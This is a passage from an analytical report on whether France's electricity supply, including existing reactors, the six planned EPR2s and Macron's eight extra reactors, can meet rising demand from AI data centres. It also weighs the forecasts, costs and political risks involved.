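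Data centres explain only part of the increase. *Avec ou sans nucléaire ?* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that RTE now expects them to use 50 TWh in 2050, up from 10 TWh in its 2021 study. (The book gives 680 TWh for the lowest case, not 650.) RTE also expects French forests and soils to absorb less carbon, and less wood and waste to be available to burn for energy. Electricity must therefore replace more oil and gas, partly through synthetic fuels for aircraft and ships. If the 50 TWh applies to the central case, data centres would account for about 6% of demand in 2050 and a quarter of the increase since the 2021 study.

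Котов (2026) writes in *Во Франции пересмотрели оценку спроса на электроэнергию к 2050 году*, a Russian news report, that the lowest case assumes people change their habits and use much less energy, while the highest assumes France rebuilds more of its industry. RTE also modelled a delayed transition that needs about 750 TWh, but in that case France still burns too much fossil fuel in 2050 to be carbon neutral, so a low electricity forecast can be bad for the climate.

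The Shift Project published a forecast a week before RTE's. On its high trend, data centres use 80 TWh in 2035 and up to 117 TWh in 2050. That would be more than The Shift Project expects either French transport or French industry to use by then.

The forecasts differ mainly because The Shift Project considers a scenario in which developers complete most of the projects that already have connection rights. Those rights had reached nearly 21 GW by October 2026, up from 14 GW when RTE prepared its 2025 outlook. Consuming 80 TWh a year would mean using 43% of that 21 GW on average, and consuming 117 TWh would mean using 64%. RTE assumes that many projects will fail, and that those connected by 2030 will be using only a fifth of their capacity that year.

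The Shift Project and RTE disagree mostly about how much data centres' electricity use will grow over the next nine years. Between 2035 and 2050, The Shift Project's figure grows by a little under half, and RTE's grows by slightly more than half if its fast path leads to its new 2050 figure. If data centres are using about 30 TWh in 2035, The Shift Project's 117 TWh for 2050 will look unlikely, but if they are already using 80 TWh, RTE's 50 TWh for 2050 will be far too low.

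The Shift Project's comparisons also make data centres' electricity demand look especially large. It describes 80 TWh as twice what electrified transport will use in 2035 and four times what hydrogen production will use. That implies about 40 TWh for transport and 20 TWh for hydrogen, much closer to RTE's slow path than to its fast one. On the fast path, 80 TWh is about 1.4 times what transport would use and twice what hydrogen would use. Data centres' demand would still be very large, but if France met its climate targets, it would have other large users of electricity too.

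If data centres used 117 TWh instead of the 50 TWh in RTE's central case, total demand in 2050 would be about 877 TWh. This is within RTE's range, but France would need another 67 TWh a year, roughly the output of five or six large reactors.

### Do data centres compete with the switch from fossil fuels?

Critics say data centres are reserving electricity and grid capacity that France needs to stop burning oil and gas. LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA en France* (2026), a report on The Shift Project's study, says these reservations already compete with industrial decarbonisation projects. The Shift Project considers the present surplus a very risky basis for building data centres, since it could disappear by 2035 if France electrifies as planned.

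The climate argument for supplying electric cars first is strong. An electric car uses about a third of the energy of a petrol car, so each terawatt-hour of electricity replaces about three of fuel and avoids roughly 0.8 million tonnes of CO₂. That is more than twice the saving from exporting the same electricity to replace output from an efficient gas plant. A data centre drawing 1 GW all year would use as much electricity as about 4.5 million electric cars, usually without replacing any fuel.

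RTE says France won't have to choose between supplying electricity to transport, industry, buildings and data centres in the next decade. For example, it says France could supply new data centres and also use about 20 TWh to make enough synthetic fuel to replace 5% of the fossil fuel used by ships and aircraft. The government working group's *Rapport Groupe de travail numérique sur l'électrification des usages* repeats this conclusion to support its case for more data centres.

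That conclusion is convincing for the amounts RTE studied, at most 32 TWh for data centres in 2035, but it does not show that France could supply 80 TWh as easily. Even the Shift Project considers the risk of conflict limited until 2035, unless wind and solar power grow more slowly than planned. The two organisations disagree less about the next few years than their public statements suggest.

They disagree more about who benefits from selling the surplus. RTE estimates that in 2030 the system would cost 7% more per megawatt-hour on the slow path than on the fast one, and 10% more if demand stayed flat, because weak demand spreads fixed costs over less electricity. On this evidence, the industry is right that steady buyers help pay for the system.

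But data centres would contribute little. The 7% corresponds to a 40 TWh difference in demand, so 10 TWh of demand from data centres would lower the cost by a little under 2%. Using the same 10 TWh in cars or factories would lower it by about as much and also reduce fuel imports.

Using up the whole surplus would also be risky. RTE calculates that the 2022 shortage raised the cost of French electricity production by about 40% that year, far more than the extra cost of having too much capacity. It therefore recommends keeping a reasonable margin.

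If electricity became scarce, data centres would probably not be the first users priced out. At the price Mistral paid, a chip used for five years costs about €10,000 a year. Doubling the 2025 market price of electricity would add about €1,300 a year to the cost of running it. An AI company could often absorb that, but a factory facing the same price rise might keep its gas boilers rather than switch to electricity.

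### Which uses are arriving, and which are late?

France is adopting electric cars too slowly for the fast path. Buyers bought more than 490,000 electric cars and vans in 2023, but sales slipped in 2024 and stagnated in the first half of 2025, after the government reduced its subsidies. To have 8 million on the road in 2030, France needs sales to reach about 1.2 million a year by then. The switch to electric heavy lorries has barely begun, with about 700 sold in 2024.

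Sales of heat pumps that feed radiators or underfloor heating fell from 310,000 in 2023 to about 185,000 in 2024. Industrial companies have replaced some gas boilers and furnaces with electric ones, but most of these projects are small. The electric furnace that Saint-Gobain PAM installed in eastern France to replace a coal-fired one draws 20 MW, while SoftBank's first phase would draw up to 3,100 MW.

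Hydrogen is the furthest behind. At the end of 2024, France had only 35 MW of equipment for making it from electricity, but the government's goal is up to 4.5 GW in 2030. RTE connected the first large plant, Air Liquide's Normand'Hy near the mouth of the Seine, in the autumn of 2025. Some developers are competing to supply the same customers, so several of the planned plants will probably never open.

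Data centres are also behind their contracts, but RTE is more confident about them than about factories. On the slow path, it expects developers to complete 30% of the data centre capacity due before 2030, compared with 15% for hydrogen and 10% for industry. Data centre investors have more money and less reason to wait for public subsidies. France could therefore build many of its planned data centres but few of the factories and hydrogen plants. That would use part of the surplus but do little to reduce the country's dependence on oil and gas.

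If demand reached the fast path's 510 TWh around 2030 and SoftBank's first phase added another 16 TWh, France would probably still have enough electricity in a normal year. Net exports would fall from 92 TWh to about 17 TWh if production did not grow, or to 35 TWh with the wind and solar already secured. But reactors produced about 94 TWh less in 2022 than in 2025, and another year like 2022 would turn the surplus into a large deficit.

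Supply would be tighter in winter than the annual total suggests. RTE currently expects to need emergency measures for less than 0.1 hours a year, far below the legal limit of three hours. But it says that on the fast path, France will need more capacity for winter peaks between 2030 and 2035. New data centres, heat pumps and factories would all add to demand on the same cold evenings unless some could cut back.

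The greatest risk comes after 2030, because France has to decide how much to build before it knows which projects will go ahead. On the slow path, RTE says, France could temporarily build less wind and solar, especially small solar installations, which would save money while demand remained weak. But if demand from data centres and electric cars then rose at the same time, the country could run short of electricity in the mid-2030s, before any new large reactor was ready. According to Enerdata's account of the outlook, RTE wants to limit any slowdown so that it does not harm the companies that build renewable plants.

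Data centre owners could reduce that risk by signing long contracts early, since producers would then know they had buyers. A reserved connection does not give the same assurance. If supply fell behind demand, some operators might turn to gas. The Shift Project knows of no French data centre that runs directly on gas, but in 2025 several in Ireland already had contracts to connect to the gas network for that purpose.

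### Should France rank or cap electricity uses?

The Shift Project's 2025 report *Intelligence artificielle, données, calculs* called for limiting French data centres' electricity use to around 40 TWh in 2050. It argued that France could not reach carbon neutrality without a cap, even with low-carbon electricity. RTE's new scenarios weaken the case for that exact number, since they reach carbon neutrality with data centres using 50 TWh. But RTE has not yet published its detailed analysis of the scenarios' costs, and a higher limit would require more power stations.

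A cap would also conflict with decisions France has already made. At a load factor of 60%, 40 TWh a year would supply 7.6 GW of data centres, just over a third of the capacity data centres had reserved by October 2026. The state would have to cancel contracts, limit how much electricity each site could use, or wait for most of those projects to fail. Cancelling contracts could be expensive, and waiting would work only if RTE's low completion rates proved correct.

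Ranking projects at the connection stage would be easier, because companies would not yet have spent money on buildings and chips. RTE's planned "first ready, first served" rule would not favour a factory that replaces coal over a data centre that is equally ready. To favour the factory, the authorities would need a separate test of public benefit, such as how much fuel a project replaces for each megawatt it reserves.

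Such a test would be hard to apply fairly. A hospital's computing may be very useful without replacing any fuel, and a new battery factory saves fuel only when people drive the electric cars that use its batteries. Officials would also have to predict which companies will succeed, and a low-ranked data centre might be built in a country with dirtier electricity instead.

RTE can ease the conflict over grid capacity without ranking customers by priority. It plans to increase "overbooking", which means promising more connection capacity than the grid could supply if every site drew its full power at once. This is a sensible way to connect factories now, because connected data centres use only about a fifth of their capacity. It becomes riskier as AI sites use more of their capacity, and RTE would then need either new lines or customers willing to reduce their demand at short notice.

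## When could new reactors add to the supply?

The first of the six large reactors France already plans is due to start in 2038, about eight years after SoftBank expects to finish its first French sites. The eight more that Macron promised in December 2026 would come later. Data centres that open around 2030 will therefore depend on France's existing reactors, supplemented by new wind and solar farms.

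### Macron's eight extra reactors

On 1 December 2026 Macron told the news site Politico, in an interview about AI, that he would announce eight more reactors. He wanted "big ones, like the EPR", the type EDF has just built at Flamanville in Normandy. He called energy "clearly one of the bottlenecks in the AI race" and said cheap low-carbon electricity put France in a very good position. He gave no cost, site or timetable, according to RFI's *France to build eight more nuclear reactors, as Macron eyes AI race* (2026). Boursorama's *EPR : Macron va annoncer "dans quelques jours" huit nouveaux réacteurs* (2026) quotes him as promising the announcement "dans quelques jours" (within a few days).

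The plan for these reactors is older than the AI argument for them, and France would have faced a decision on eight of them in 2026 even without an AI boom. Macron announced the first six in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT appeared, and raised the option of eight more in the same speech. In PPE3, the government aimed to be able to decide on the eight as early as 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear central in France's latest energy strategy*.

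The Nuclear Policy Council was due to meet on 8 December to decide whether to build eight more reactors, and where. The evening before, Euronews' *Macron to confirm eight new reactors amid debate over France's nuclear revival* (2026) reported that Macron was expected to confirm them, bringing the number of planned reactors to 14. He was also due to formally launch the first six on 8 December, according to Boursorama's *Macron va donner le coup d'envoi du nouveau programme nucléaire en France* (2026). After political approval, EDF would still need to find the money, obtain permits and make its own investment decision on the eight.

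Local politicians at Tricastin, which has a working nuclear plant, and at Creys-Malville, where EDF is dismantling one, have asked for some of the eight new reactors, according to La Tribune's *Nucléaire : en Isère et dans l'Ain, élus et acteurs économiques favorables* (2026). Local support could spare EDF some of the opposition that data centre developers have met. But both sites are on the Rhône, so new reactors there would rely for cooling on a river that gets warm in summer.

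### The six reactors already planned

The six reactors are EPR2s, a simplified version of the Flamanville reactor, each with a capacity of about 1.67 GW. EDF will build them in pairs, first at Penly, then at Gravelines near Dunkirk and finally at Bugey, east of Lyon. All three sites already have working reactors. If each EPR2 produces about 12 TWh a year, the six will supply around 72 TWh a year. Eight more would add 96 TWh, slightly more than France's net exports in 2025.

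EDF began preparing the Penly site in 2024. In August 2026 the government authorised similar work for the two Gravelines reactors, under a decree that also covers land in Loon-Plage, according to World Nuclear News' *Second EPR site authorised for site preparations* (2026). SoftBank has chosen Loon-Plage for one of its data centres, so it and EDF may compete for the same builders and electricians.

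EDF's cost estimate for the six reactors rose from €51.7 billion to €67.4 billion in 2023, then to €72.8 billion in December 2025, a 41% increase overall before the main construction had begun. The Cour des comptes, the state audit office, puts the cost at €84 billion. Most of the gap between EDF's latest estimate and the auditors' is inflation, because EDF uses 2020 prices and the auditors use 2025 prices. These figures come from World Nuclear News' *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, France’s auditor warns* (2026).

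The state plans to lend EDF 60% of the money, or about €44 billion based on EDF's cost estimate, and EDF has to find the rest. The loan would be interest-free, which matters a great deal for a plant that earns nothing for a decade. It would come from the savings fund of the Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution that manages much of the money in French regulated savings accounts.

Once the new reactors are running, a contract for difference would protect EDF from low prices. The state would pay EDF the difference whenever the market price fell below an agreed level, which will be at most €100 per MWh in 2024 euros. At 2025's average market price of €61, the state would pay up to €39 per MWh, or about €2.8 billion a year for all six reactors. Existing reactors produce electricity for around €60 per MWh, so the cheap nuclear power that Macron offers AI companies comes from plants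 that France built decades ago. Power from the new reactors will not be as cheap, although taxpayers may pay part of the difference.

Low electricity prices also make construction harder to finance. The auditors warn that if prices are below €70 per MWh, EDF would need to raise far more money and might need extra help from the state. The regulator's estimates of EDF's nuclear revenue for 2026 and 2027 are already below that level. The state could help by giving up its cash dividends from EDF, but the auditors calculate that this could cost public finances up to €65 billion between 2026 and 2040.

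### The investment decision and EU approval

EDF planned to make a provisional investment decision on new reactors before the end of December 2026, according to two unnamed people cited in the Reuters report *France's EDF nears investment decision on new nuclear reactors, say sources* (Crellin, 2026). The decision would let EDF order parts, hire staff and award contracts in 2027. EDF was already discussing contracts worth €14 billion with the French builders Bouygues, Eiffage and Vinci.

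The decision is provisional because the European Commission has not yet approved the state's support. In April 2026 it opened an in-depth investigation into the loan, the price guarantee and how EDF and the state share risks, according to energynews.pro's *European Commission Investigates State Aid for EDF’s EPR2 Reactors* (2026). The Commission wants to ensure the aid will not strengthen EDF's hold on the French market. EDF has offered to auction 3,000 MW, about 7% of its annual output, through long-term contracts to rival suppliers, who could then compete with it to supply data centres.

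The Commission may not rule until well into 2027. If EDF started spending before then and the Commission demanded large changes, EDF would have spent money on terms that no longer applied. But waiting would also cost money, because EDF's suppliers have staff ready to start making parts, and it would add a year or two to an already long wait for the reactors.

### What Flamanville 3 suggests about 2038

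France has completed only one reactor this century, Flamanville 3. EDF started building it in December 2007 and expected to finish in 2012, at a cost of €3.3 billion. The reactor first supplied the grid in December 2024. By then EDF's estimate of the construction cost, in 2015 prices and without interest, was €13.2 billion, four times the original figure.

EDF now wants to build each EPR2 in 70 months, a little under six years, compared with 17 years for Flamanville (Davies, 2026, *EDF Aiming For 70-Month Construction Target For New EPR2 Nuclear Plants*, in the trade publication NucNet). In October 2026, EDF was still working on the changes that would make this possible.

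The start date is less clear. World Nuclear News gives 2027, while NEI Magazine writes that construction at Penly will not begin before 2029. The 2027 date probably refers to heavy site work and the 2029 date to the first concrete for a reactor building, from which construction time is usually measured. If so, the 2038 date allows about nine years to build the first reactor, well over the 70-month target.

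The first EPR at Taishan in China took roughly nine years to build, and at that pace a reactor begun in 2029 would start in 2038. The EPR at Olkiluoto in Finland took about as long as Flamanville, and at Flamanville's pace the same reactor would start in 2046. A delay that long is unlikely to happen again, because Flamanville was the first French EPR and followed a long gap in which the industry had lost much of its experience. EDF can learn from those mistakes, but nobody has built an EPR2 before. Reuters describes the aim as a first reactor "by" 2038, whereas the auditors write "at the earliest", which fits Flamanville's history better. A start in the early 2040s would not be surprising.

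| Date | Data centres | Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Work under way on SoftBank's first sites, on Macron's timetable | Possible EU ruling on the aid for the six EPR2s |
| 2028 | Fouju due to open | Oldest existing reactors start to reach 50 years |
| End of 2029 to 2031 | SoftBank's first 3.1 GW due | Work on the first EPR2 at an early stage |
| Early 2030s | More sites filling up | Construction of a first small reactor due to start |
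| 2038 | SoftBank's first sites about eight years old | First EPR2 due, and oldest existing reactors start to reach 60 years |
| 2046 | SoftBank's first sites about 16 years old | First EPR2 starts if it takes as long as Flamanville 3 |

### What the existing reactors can add

In PPE3, the government wants the reactors to produce between 380 and 420 TWh a year by the first half of the 2030s. They produced 373 TWh in 2025, and could already come close to the middle of that range without holding back output, if there were enough fuel and buyers at the right times. Over a whole year, the existing fleet could therefore supply the roughly 16 TWh that SoftBank's first phase might use.

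EDF can produce more by shortening the stops for refuelling and maintenance. If every reactor were out of service one week less each year, the fleet could generate about 10 TWh more. EDF would gain most by finishing these stops on time, especially before winter. The heavier inspection programme that RTE expects after 2026 will make this harder.

EDF could also increase the power of some existing reactors (an "uprate"). It could fit more efficient turbines, which turn the same heat into more electricity, or run the reactors at higher power. Running a reactor at higher power reduces its safety margins, so EDF would need the safety authority's approval. Each 1% increase across the fleet would add 0.6 GW, or about 4 TWh a year at the current rate of use. An increase of several per cent would be useful, but EDF would have to spread the work over many planned shutdowns.

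Flamanville 3, the other source of growth, was still in testing in 2025 and could supply around 10 TWh in a normal year. Together, these improvements could add as much electricity as two or three EPR2s, much of it before 2035, though they would help less on the coldest winter evenings.

### What they can lose, and who decides how long they run

French reactors have no fixed closing date. Every ten years, EDF must check each reactor against its original safety requirements and compare it with more recent standards. The nuclear safety authority, ASNR, first decides what EDF must do on all reactors of the same type, then examines each reactor and sets conditions for its next ten years. In 2021, the authority agreed in principle that the 900 MW reactors could run beyond 40 years, and in 2025 it did the same for the 1,300 MW reactors.

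EDF can replace steam generators, pumps and control systems, but not the steel vessel that holds the fuel or the concrete building around it. Years of neutron bombardment make the vessel's steel more brittle. Inspectors therefore look closely at both when considering whether a reactor can run longer.

The government wants existing reactors to run for 50 or even 60 years, provided they are safe. The reactors from France's large building programme entered service from 1978, so the first will reach 50 in 2028 and 60 in 2038. A data centre that opens in 2030 and runs for 20 years would need many of them to pass two more reviews. Each 900 MW reactor that closed would cut the supply by about 6 TWh a year.

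Even if all the existing reactors run for 60 years, the first could close in the same year that the first EPR2 starts up. The six 910 MW reactors at Gravelines total about 5.5 GW, while the new pair there would supply about 3.3 GW. All six EPR2s would replace only 11 reactors of that size. According to Crellin, the programme is meant to replace output from ageing reactors and avoid a steep fall in nuclear generation from the middle of the century. The EPR2s may therefore add little to the total supply for AI unless many old reactors run for more than 60 years.

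A fault shared by several reactors could reduce output much sooner, as stress corrosion did in 2022. EDF now knows how to find and repair that problem, but a different one could appear as the reactors age. A data centre owner can do little about this except buy electricity from several sources.

Hot rivers are a smaller risk because they reduce output mainly in summer, though the losses will probably grow as the climate warms. Penly and Gravelines are on the coast and use seawater, so most of the first six EPR2s will avoid the problem.

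### Could anything else come sooner?

Small modular reactors are unlikely to help much before the late 2030s. The government wants construction of the first one to begin around the start of the 2030s, and a first model usually takes years to build and test. Each reactor would produce about 300 MW, so France would need ten to supply SoftBank's first phase at full power. No French factory is making them in series yet.

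Wind and solar farms can start producing much sooner. The projects already secured would add about as much electricity by 2030 as one and a half EPR2s. They produce little on still winter evenings, when data centres would need batteries, imports or the existing reactors and dams. But wind and solar are the only large new source of low-carbon electricity that France can count on for the early 2030s.

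### Should France build reactors for AI?

Macron's argument is stronger on financing than on timing, because demand from data centres would give EDF more income while it builds. If 5 GW of data centres raised French prices by €11 per MWh, a rough figure derived from the SFEN study, the 2025 average would rise from €61 to about €72, just above the level below which the auditors worry about EDF's finances. But households and factories would pay much of that increase, so they would be helping to fund the reactors through their electricity bills.

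EDF also hopes a longer series will reduce the cost of each reactor. Engineers can reuse the design, suppliers can invest in tools they will use 14 times instead of six, and experienced workers can move from one site to the next. EDF's latest estimate for the first six is about €12 billion each in 2020 prices. Without any savings, eight more would cost about €97 billion, so a 10% saving would be worth nearly €10 billion. But the savings depend on keeping the design stable, and the estimate for the first six has only risen so far.

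The main objection is that AI companies can change their plans much faster than EDF can build a reactor. A reactor should run for at least 60 years, while a data centre's owner may replace its chips after five, and EDF's nuclear allocation contracts last 10 or 15. A twelve-year contract that began in 2030 would end in 2042, only four years after the first EPR2 is due. If chips became far more efficient, or investors lost interest in AI, the companies whose demand had justified the eight extra reactors might leave before they were finished.

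France would probably still find a use for the electricity, since it will have old reactors to replace and more electric cars and factories to supply. The greater danger is that the state would guarantee EDF up to €100 per MWh for electricity worth much less on the market. Long contracts with data centres could reduce this risk, but only if they began when the new reactors did and lasted for decades. No AI company has made such a commitment in France.

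RTE expects data centres to use 50 TWh in 2050, about half of what eight new reactors would produce, so on that forecast AI alone doesn't justify building them. In the Shift Project's high forecast, data centres would use 117 TWh, more than the eight reactors would produce. Replacing old reactors is a better reason to build, because France knows how old they are but can only guess how much computing it will host in 2050.

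Opponents question whether France needs any new reactors. Réseau Sortir du nucléaire's *Relance du nucléaire*, a statement by a French anti-nuclear network, points out that two of the five scenarios RTE published on 2 December 2026 include no new reactors, and that Macron had announced his choice the day before. The timing was poor, because RTE's work should inform such a decision. But a scenario without new reactors may be possible and still cost more.

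The network also reports that the Caisse des Dépôts told a hearing at the Assemblée nationale on 2 December that it could not finance eight more reactors. If that is right, the state cannot repeat the loan it designed for the first six. It would have to borrow more itself, find private investors or ask electricity users to pay during construction.

### What the presidential candidates would do

French voters will choose Macron's successor in 2027, with a first round on 18 April and a probable second round on 2 May. All the main candidates except Jean-Luc Mélenchon support building reactors, according to Politico, as reported by RFI, but they disagree on how many and what type.

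Mélenchon's left-wing party, France Unbowed, opposes new reactors and wants France to move to renewable energy. In late November, Crellin said Mélenchon was likely to reach the second round but unlikely to win. If he won, he could easily stop the eight extra reactors and might cancel the first six, though breaking signed contracts would be expensive.

Marine Le Pen's far-right National Rally led the polls at that time. It supports nuclear power and would restrict wind and solar development, according to *INSIGHT* (2026), an analysis by the energy market information company ICIS. But the National Rally and the right-wing Republicans, who also support nuclear power, are reluctant to commit to the new EDF reactors that Macron plans beyond the first six.

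Raphaël Glucksmann, on the centre-left, also favours nuclear power but wants to know more about costs and construction times before ordering the eight reactors. Waiting would protect France from committing to a design that proves too expensive. But EDF would not have good evidence from Penly for several years, and a gap in orders could lose it some of the savings from building in series. Macron's centrist camp broadly supports building reactors alongside wind and solar.

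EDF has good reason to sign contracts for the first six reactors before the election, because a new president would find it harder to cancel a project that employs thousands of people. The other eight reactors don't have that protection. ICIS expects the next government could revise France's energy targets as early as 2027, and the president will also need support in parliament to pass new laws.

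For data centres due around 2030, the candidates' plans for wind and solar matter more than their plans for reactors. Wind and solar are the only large source of low-carbon electricity that France can add before the first EPR2. If a National Rally government restricted new wind and solar farms, the data centres would depend more on reactors that are already close to 50 years old.
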